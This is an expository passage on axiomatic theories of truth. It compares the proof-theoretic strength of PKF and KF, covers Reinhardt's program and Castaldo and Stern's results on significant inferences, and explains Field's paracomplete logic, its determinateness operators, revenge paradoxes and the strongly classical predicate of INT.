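PKF proves φ exactly when it proves T⌜φ⌝, so it avoids the mismatch that troubled Reinhardt. Everything PKF proves is true in all fixed points. PKF also proves φ ∨ ¬φ for every arithmetical φ, and so contains all of classical PA. Halbach and Horsten use this to answer Feferman's complaint about reasoning in non-classical logics. They argue that mathematicians can reason as before except when they use the truth predicate.

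### Why PKF proves less than KF

PKF contains PA but proves fewer arithmetical sentences than KF. Logicians measure the difference with transfinite induction, which extends ordinary induction to longer orderings. By ordinary induction, if a property holds of each number whenever it holds of all smaller ones, it holds of all natural numbers. The same reasoning works on a list of all the even numbers followed by all the odd ones: 0, 2, 4, …, 1, 3, 5, …. This ordering is twice as long as the usual one because a second infinite sequence follows the first.

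Ordinal numbers measure the lengths of such orderings. The usual ordering of the natural numbers has length ω, and the ordering just described has length ω·2. Placing infinitely many sequences of length ω one after another gives ω², infinitely many of those give ω³, and so on. The first ordinal beyond all of these is ω^ω. Raising ω to the power ω^ω, then raising ω to the power of the result, and so on, leads to a much larger ordinal called ε₀. For formulas containing T, PKF proves transfinite induction only for ordinals below ω^ω, while KF proves it for all ordinals below ε₀.

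With longer transfinite inductions, one can define higher hierarchies of truth predicates. In PKF, one can define a Tarski-style truth predicate for arithmetical sentences, then another for sentences that may also contain the first predicate, and so on. To use classical logic at a given level, one must prove that every sentence of that level is either true or not true. Transfinite induction extends this proof to higher levels, and in PKF it covers the levels for all ordinals below ω^ω. KF has the strength of a hierarchy with a level for each ordinal below ε₀.

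Halbach and Horsten compare PKF and KF using ramified analysis, a theory of sets of numbers in which the definition of a set may refer only to sets at lower levels. PKF proves the same arithmetical sentences as ramified analysis with levels below ω^ω, and KF proves the same ones as ramified analysis with levels below ε₀.

PKF falls short because its conditional is too weak. Suppose a property holds of each ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones. For each number k, PKF can derive a sequent that leads from "the property holds below β" to "the property holds below β + ω^k". Each derivation builds on the one for the previous k. Reaching ω^ω requires a single proof that covers every k. The usual method, due to Gerhard Gentzen, is to apply induction to the sentence "if the property holds below β, it holds below β + ω^k". This works in KF, but in PKF the inference may be correct while the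 corresponding "if … then" sentence has no truth value, so there is no sentence to apply the induction to.

Halbach and Horsten conclude that KF's extra arithmetic comes from "essential detours through truth-valueless territory". They also believe Reinhardt's Challenge has no solution, because they think any natural axiomatization of Kripke's theory in strong Kleene logic will be as weak as PKF. They call this claim tentative, since "natural" has no mathematical definition. If it is right, it is also a problem for Feferman's project, because PKF is too weak to capture everything that accepting PA commits one to, and KF, in their view, adds commitments that do not come from PA.

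### Closing the gap

Halbach and Nicolai, in *On the costs of nonclassical logic* (2018), later showed that the difference arises only when induction is extended to formulas containing T. They compared versions of KF and PKF that allow induction only for formulas without T, and found that PKF then proves exactly the sentences that KF proves true. Their main versions also lack Cons and let sentences be both true and false. PKF's truth rules are therefore not weaker than KF's axioms in this respect.

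Halbach and Nicolai count this against non-classical logic. Mathematicians use induction in every subject without justifying it anew each time, so a theory of truth that limits its use damages mathematical reasoning as well as reasoning about truth. They expect this to worry people who regard adopting a non-classical logic for "true" as a minor change confined to reasoning about truth. It will not persuade someone who already believes that classical reasoning with "true" is incorrect, because that person never thought the stronger forms of induction were justified.

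Nicolai closed the gap by strengthening PKF, also in 2018. *KF, PKF, and Reinhardt's Program* adds a rule for transfinite induction up to every ordinal below ε₀. The resulting theory, PKF⁺, proves exactly the sentences that full KF proves true. It therefore axiomatizes the significant sentences non-classically, but it assumes the inductions that KF can prove.

KF's greater strength gives an instrumentalist a reason to use it, but also makes its use harder to justify. *Iterated reflection over full disquotational truth* (2017) notes that classical theories such as KF usually prove more sentences true than their non-classical counterparts do, and that some authors count this as a clear advantage. The additional sentences are true in every fixed point. But an instrument needed to reach some conclusions requires more justification than one that only shortens proofs.

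### From sentences to inferences

In the published version of *KF, PKF, and Reinhardt's Program* (2023), Luca Castaldo and Johannes Stern argue that Halbach and Horsten gave up on Reinhardt too early. The negative answer treats the significant part of KF as a set of sentences, but the logic of that part is non-classical, and in such a logic inferences matter more than sentences. They call the inference from Γ to Δ significant if KF proves that whenever all sentences in Γ are true, at least one sentence in Δ is true. A significant sentence is the special case in which Γ is empty and Δ contains only that sentence. The step from A to ¬¬A is a significant inference, even though the axiom that licenses it in KF is not a significant sentence.

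Castaldo and Stern's main theorem answers the part of Reinhardt's request that concerned inferences. It covers two versions of KF with less induction. One allows induction only for arithmetical formulas. The other has "internal" induction, by which A(n) is true for every n if A(0) is true and A(n+1) is true whenever A(n) is. For each version, they find a variant of PKF that derives exactly the significant inferences. The variant that matches KF with internal induction has PKF's full induction rule. Full KF goes further because it also permits induction on statements such as "if A(n) is true, then B(n) is true", which Gentzen's method requires.

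Castaldo and Stern had to change the logic of PKF slightly for versions of KF with Cons. Given Cons, the inference from a sentence and its negation to any conclusion is significant. Halbach and Horsten's PKF does not allow this inference, because their system also requires falsity to pass from the right side of a sequent to the left. Castaldo and Stern therefore add a rule that allows it.

The proof translates classical steps into non-classical ones by moving negated atomic sentences to the other side of the arrow and removing the negation. For example, KF's theorem ¬T⌜λ⌝ becomes a sequent with T⌜λ⌝ on the left and nothing on the right. It means that anything would follow from the truth of λ. A non-classical reasoner can accept this without asserting that λ is not true. The translation works only if one first simplifies the KF proof so that its intermediate steps have a suitable form. Full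 induction prevents this simplification, so the theorem covers only the weaker versions.

Castaldo and Stern use the theorem to answer yes to a revised dispensability question. Every significant inference of these theories has a KF derivation in which each step is itself a significant inference. Here a derivation is a tree of sequents instead of a list of sentences. Given any KF derivation of T⌜φ⌝, they add T⌜φ⌝ to the right side of every sequent in it. Suppose the original derivation contains ⇒ λ, which is not significant. The new derivation contains ⇒ λ, T⌜φ⌝ instead, which means that at least one of λ and T⌜φ⌝ holds. This sequent is significant because T⌜φ⌝ is.

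This shows very little about the classical steps. The new sequent is significant only because of the added conclusion, and the same addition would make any other step significant, however doubtful. The construction also does not need PKF. If KF proves T⌜φ⌝, it also proves T⌜T⌜φ⌝⌝, and then every sequent with T⌜φ⌝ on the right is significant. So the construction works even for full KF, for which Castaldo and Stern leave the question open. It succeeds where Halbach and Horsten's version failed because a sequent derivation can begin with an axiom that already has extra formulas attached. In a list of theorems, the axiom must first appear on its own line, and that line is not significant. Castaldo and Stern say that their question is weaker than the original one.

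The main theorem provides the real support for Reinhardt's program. If one of the weaker versions of KF proves T⌜φ⌝, a variant of PKF proves φ without using classical logic. Someone who trusts PKF can then use KF as a convenient way to find out what PKF proves. Castaldo and Stern add that this person may still be unable to follow the KF proof, since its steps need not be valid in PKF. They also report a referee's view that they have replaced Reinhardt's program with a different one, and reply that Reinhardt left the details too vague to settle the matter.

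No corresponding theorem has been proved for full KF. Castaldo and Stern claimed in their 2020 preprint that the positive result held there too, but in the published version they limit it to the weaker versions of KF and thank a referee for catching a serious mistake. They expect variants of PKF⁺ to derive exactly the significant inferences of full KF. Nicolai's methods can be used to show this for sentences, but they do not carry over directly to sequents.

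Even a proof would leave open whether PKF⁺ is independent of KF in the sense Reinhardt wanted, because its extra transfinite induction needs a justification that does not come from KF. Castaldo and Stern think the answer depends on what the theory of truth is for. If it is meant to help lay the foundations of mathematics, as Feferman intended, one should not simply assume induction up to ε₀. If classical mathematics is already available and the theory only has to describe truth, they see no reason not to assume this induction.

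## Field's answer: giving up excluded middle for the Liar

Reinhardt kept classical logic as an instrument and restricted what one may assert. Field (2008), in *Saving Truth from Paradox*, gives up classical logic for sentences such as the Liar. His theory is "paracomplete", meaning that it does not assume excluded middle for every sentence. This lets truth stay transparent, so φ and T⌜φ⌝ can replace each other everywhere outside quotation marks. Excluded middle remains available in arithmetic, set theory and, for the most part, wherever the word "true" does not occur.

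### Why Field rejects KF

Field regards "true" as a logical device for generalizing. McGee (2010) explains in *Field's Logic of Truth* that "Everything the Pope says is true" replaces infinitely many sentences of the form "If the Pope says that φ, then φ". The device works only if a sentence and the claim that it is true are interchangeable, even under a negation.

In KF, calling a remark untrue is no longer a way to disagree with it. If Jones's only remark is λ, KF proves both the remark and that the remark is not true. Field considers it incoherent to accept a sentence and also accept that it is not true. He makes the same objection to accepting a sentence's negation while accepting that the sentence is true, which KF requires when Comp replaces Cons. Without either axiom, KF still proves that either λ and ¬T⌜λ⌝, or T⌜λ⌝ and ¬λ. Any classical theory must prove this, so Field blames excluded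 middle.

### Rejecting a sentence and its negation

The KF proof of λ supposes T⌜λ⌝ and derives a contradiction. Field accepts the derivation, because transparency turns T⌜λ⌝ into λ, which is the sentence ¬T⌜λ⌝. KF then concludes ¬T⌜λ⌝ by reductio. This step is valid in classical logic, where either T⌜λ⌝ or ¬T⌜λ⌝ holds and the contradiction rules out T⌜λ⌝. Without excluded middle, ruling out T⌜λ⌝ does not establish ¬T⌜λ⌝. Reductio is invalid in K3, so the proof does not establish ¬T⌜λ⌝ or λ. Field has to give up reductio along with excluded middle because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, reductio alone is enough to recreate the paradox.

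Field does not merely leave excluded middle for λ unproved. Given transparency, it leads to absurdity in K3:

1. Suppose λ ∨ ¬λ.
2. If λ holds, then ¬T⌜λ⌝, because that is the sentence λ. By transparency, ¬λ.
3. If ¬λ holds, then ¬¬T⌜λ⌝, and so T⌜λ⌝. By transparency, λ.
4. Either way, λ ∧ ¬λ.
5. In K3, as in classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, including 0=1.

Field rejects λ ∨ ¬λ, and with it both λ and ¬λ. But he cannot assert ¬(λ ∨ ¬λ), because under the Kleene rules that is equivalent to ¬λ ∧ λ. He also cannot say that λ is neither true nor false, because by transparency and the same rules that is equivalent to saying that λ is both.

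Rejecting a sentence is therefore different from asserting its negation or having no opinion. Someone who has not seen how a coin landed might believe "heads" and "not heads" to degree 1/2 each. Field allows a person's degrees of belief in a sentence and its negation to add up to less than 1, and recommends degree 0 for both λ and ¬λ, regardless of any further evidence about λ.

Rejection has to remain an attitude, because a connective that expressed it would bring back the paradox. Suppose one could assert Nφ exactly when one should reject φ, and let ν be a sentence equivalent to Nν. Then one could assert ν exactly when one should reject it. Restall (2010), in *What are we to accept, and what are we to reject*, argues that Field needs a clearer account of how accepting and rejecting are related, because Field's treatment of properties otherwise leads to a paradox of its own.

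### A new conditional

Kripke's theory already lets one reject both λ and ¬λ. But it lacks a usable "if", since even "if λ then λ" has no truth value in a fixed point. McGee notes that "Every true sentence is true" and some instances of Tarski's schema are missing from Kripke's fixed points for this reason.

Field keeps the Kleene rules for the old connectives and adds a new conditional, →. Field (2002), in *Saving the Truth Schema from Paradox*, had already proposed such a connective, with transparency holding even inside it. To show that the 2008 version is consistent, Field assigns each sentence the value 1, ½ or 0 in a series of stages:

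- At stage 0, every sentence of the form φ → ψ has the value ½.
- At each stage, one holds the values of these conditionals fixed and carries out Kripke's construction to find the values of all other sentences. Sentences that are neither true nor false get ½.
- At the next stage, φ → ψ gets the value 1 if the value of φ was no greater than that of ψ. Otherwise it gets 0.
- At a stage with infinitely many predecessors and no last one, a conditional gets 1 if the comparison has come out in its favor from some point on, 0 if it has gone against it from some point on, and ½ otherwise.

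A sentence's final value is the one it eventually keeps, or ½ if its value never settles. The model supports asserting exactly the sentences with final value 1.

Since φ and T⌜φ⌝ have the same value at every stage, T⌜φ⌝ → φ and φ → T⌜φ⌝ both settle on 1. The new conditional thus recovers Tarski's schema for all sentences, including λ. It also yields λ ↔ ¬λ, because λ and ¬λ both have the value ½ throughout. This is harmless, since no contradiction follows from λ ↔ ¬λ without excluded middle or reductio.

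The conditional also lets Field describe what is wrong with λ. He defines "determinately φ", or Dφ, as φ ∧ (0=0 → φ). Since 0=0 has the value 1 and λ has the value ½, the conditional 0=0 → λ settles on 0. Dλ therefore has the value 0, and ¬Dλ has the value 1. So Field can assert that λ is not determinately true, although he cannot assert that it is not true.

Field has kept working on conditionals of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his *Revisionism revisited* (2026) among the developments that followed the book.

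### Revenge

The new operator creates a new Liar. Let λ₁ be a sentence equivalent to "λ₁ is not determinately true", which by transparency is ¬Dλ₁. Field cannot assert ¬Dλ₁, because it is equivalent to λ₁, and his logic lets him infer Dλ₁ from λ₁, which contradicts ¬Dλ₁. Logicians call this kind of objection a revenge paradox, since it uses the concept that was meant to solve the problem.

Working out the first few stages shows how Field's theory treats the sentence:

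| Stage | 0=0 → λ₁ | λ₁ | Dλ₁ | DDλ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The values of λ₁ and Dλ₁ keep alternating, so both have the final value ½. But Dλ₁ never reaches 1, so the conditional 0=0 → Dλ₁ stays at 0 after stage 0, and so does DDλ₁. Field can therefore assert that λ₁ is not determinately determinately true.

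A sentence λ₂ equivalent to ¬DDλ₂ requires a third D, and so on. Field uses the truth predicate to continue the series past every finite number of D's, by saying that all of Dφ, DDφ, DDDφ and so on are true. This gives a hierarchy of ever stronger operators within a single language, unlike Tarski's hierarchy of truth predicates.

Critics want to say that λ, λ₁, λ₂ and the rest are defective in the same way. Saying this would require an operator stronger than every D in the series, and if it behaved like the others, it would produce a Liar that no operator in the language could classify. Field doubts that the idea of such an operator is intelligible. Rossi objects that Field's model is not entirely free from revenge paradoxes in any case, and credits this finding to Philip Welch, who constructed sentences in Field's language whose defect none of the determinateness operators can express.

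A different revenge objection starts from the model. Set theory proves that λ does not have the value 1, so Field can seem to have shown that λ is not true while refusing to say so. McGee raises a similar objection to Kripke, whose mathematical description of the fixed points shows that λ is neither true nor false, although that conclusion is not true in any fixed point. McGee's objection is Reinhardt's, applied to Kripke's description instead of KF's theorems.

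McGee thinks Field escapes the charge because he does not take "true" to mean "has the value 1 in the model". For Field, the model only shows that adding the new rules for "true" and → creates no new consequences for the rest of the language. Field's use of classical logic to build the model is not a problem either, because the construction belongs to set theory, where he accepts excluded middle.

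### The cost of leaving classical logic

Feferman complained in 1984 that one cannot carry on ordinary reasoning in a logic like K3. McGee considers the new conditional a large improvement and was "astonished" at how much reasoning it permits while keeping truth transparent. Where excluded middle holds, one can reason classically.

In ordinary reasoning, anyone who can infer ψ from φ can conclude "if φ then ψ". Field allows this step, called conditional proof, only where excluded middle holds. McGee gives an example. From "The Pope is speaking truly", Field can infer "If the Grand Mufti is speaking truly, then both of them are speaking truly". But he cannot conclude "If the Pope is speaking truly, then if the Grand Mufti is speaking truly, both of them are". A classical theory that McGee prefers can prove this sentence, but it cannot prove another that Field can, "If everything the Pope says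 is true, then the Grand Mufti always speaks truly if the Pope says so".

Field also cannot assert in general that modus ponens, the step from φ and φ → ψ to ψ, preserves truth. Haskell Curry's paradox shows why. Let κ be a sentence equivalent to κ → 0=1. If modus ponens preserves truth, then by transparency the following holds:

(κ ∧ (κ → 0=1)) → 0=1.

Both parts of the conjunction are equivalent to κ, so this reduces to κ → 0=1, which is κ again. Modus ponens then gives 0=1. Field therefore uses modus ponens but cannot say that it preserves truth, though he does not say that it fails to either. In *On artifacts and truth-preservation*, Standefer criticizes both how Field's theory treats claims about truth preservation and what it counts as valid. He finds that one repair solves the first problem but makes the second worse.

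The laws of the new conditional are also hard to find. Field counts an inference as valid if it preserves the value 1 in all his models, and McGee proves that no system of axioms and rules can generate all the valid sentences. Checking a proposed law may require a difficult study of the models. McGee concludes that transparency is not worth this difficulty, but he compares Field's logic to early Copernican astronomy and expects it to improve.

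McGee also offers classical logicians a reason not to switch to Field's logic. Using induction for all formulas of their language, including those with "true", they can prove every instance of "If classical logic proves φ, then φ". So they can establish any sentence that classical logic proves, including those that Field's logic does not. Field replies that, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory with finitely many axioms cannot prove all these instances. McGee answers that such a theory lacks the full induction that the proof needs. But even with full induction, the proof relies on excluded middle for sentences about truth, which is the principle it is meant to defend, so it should not persuade someone who already doubts that principle.

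Halbach and Nicolai object that a non-classical theory such as PKF loses part of KF's arithmetic. This objection does not depend on trusting classical logic for "true", because the lost theorems are about numbers, where Field accepts classical logic. Field's 2008 conditional is not an obvious remedy, because Gentzen's method for proving longer transfinite inductions turns inferences into "if … then" sentences, and Field restricts that step.

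A conditional that permits this step can close the gap. In *Nonclassical truth with classical strength*, Nicolai and co-authors form the theory KFL by adding to PKF the conditional of HYPE, a logic studied by Hannes Leitgeb. KFL is correct for Kripke's fixed points and has the same strength as KF. But truth cannot be transparent for all sentences that contain this conditional. If it were, one could suppose κ, derive 0=1, conclude κ → 0=1 by conditional proof, and from that derive κ and then 0=1. KFL therefore lacks some of the transparency that Field left classical logic to keep.

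### Strongly classical sentences

Field answers the objection from strength in *The Power of Naive Truth* (2022). He agrees that strength matters but recovers it without a new conditional. As Bruni explains in a review, Field's theory INT adds a predicate Scl, "strongly classical", to the inner logic of KF. Sentences that satisfy Scl behave classically with respect to truth, and Scl itself obeys excluded middle. Field calls a sentence strongly true if it is true and strongly classical.

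Strong truth also obeys excluded middle. Every sentence φ is either strongly classical or not. If φ is not strongly classical, it is not strongly true. If φ is strongly classical, then φ ∨ ¬φ holds, so φ is either true or not true, and therefore either strongly true or not. Classical logic therefore applies to all sentences built from arithmetic and strong truth, though it does not apply to all sentences about truth.

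This allows INT to prove KF's theorems, with KF's T read as "strongly true". For example, KF proves that "0=0 or λ" is true, and INT proves that it is strongly true. A disjunction can therefore be strongly classical when one of its parts is not. Gentzen's method also works for strong truth, because the "if … then" sentences it needs now behave classically. INT therefore has the same proof-theoretic strength as KF. Bruni reports that Field extends the result to Feferman's stronger "schematic" version of KF.

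Under the new reading, KF's Liar becomes a sentence σ equivalent to "σ is not both true and strongly classical". INT proves σ as follows:

1. Suppose σ is strongly classical. Then σ ∨ ¬σ.
2. If σ holds, it is true by transparency. It is then both true and strongly classical, which contradicts σ.
3. If ¬σ holds, then σ is both true and strongly classical. By transparency, σ holds, which contradicts ¬σ.
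4. So σ is not strongly classical. Reductio is valid here because Scl obeys excluded middle.
5. Hence σ is not both true and strongly classical, and this is equivalent to σ.
6. By transparency, σ is true.

Where KF proves λ and ¬T⌜λ⌝, INT proves σ and that σ is not strongly true. INT also proves that σ is true, so someone who asserts σ does not have to call it untrue. Reinhardt's objection applies here only if one takes strong truth to be the standard for assertion, and Field has no reason to do so.

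This resembles Čulina's defense of KF, in which T also means something narrower than truth. But Čulina needed a further language to express the sense in which KF's theorems are true, while INT contains its own transparent truth predicate. We can also consistently add to INT the principle that all its theorems are true, whereas the corresponding principle was inconsistent with KF. In a model where T is a fixed point over the ordinary natural numbers and all of INT's theorems hold, T applies to each theorem.

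However, the predicate Scl does not express what is wrong with the original Liar. INT proves that λ is not strongly classical, since excluded middle for λ is absurd, but it proves the same of σ, which Field asserts. To separate the two, one would want a predicate C that applies to exactly the sentences for which excluded middle holds.

If C itself obeyed excluded middle, it would lead to a contradiction. Let ρ be equivalent to "ρ is not both true and C". By the reasoning used for σ, C does not apply to ρ, so ρ holds. But then ρ ∨ ¬ρ also holds, so C does apply to ρ. Field's theory therefore cannot contain such a predicate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Julien Murzi and Lorenzo Rossi argued in 2020 that the main non-classical theories have this kind of limit in general and cannot characterize either the paradoxical sentences or the unparadoxical ones.
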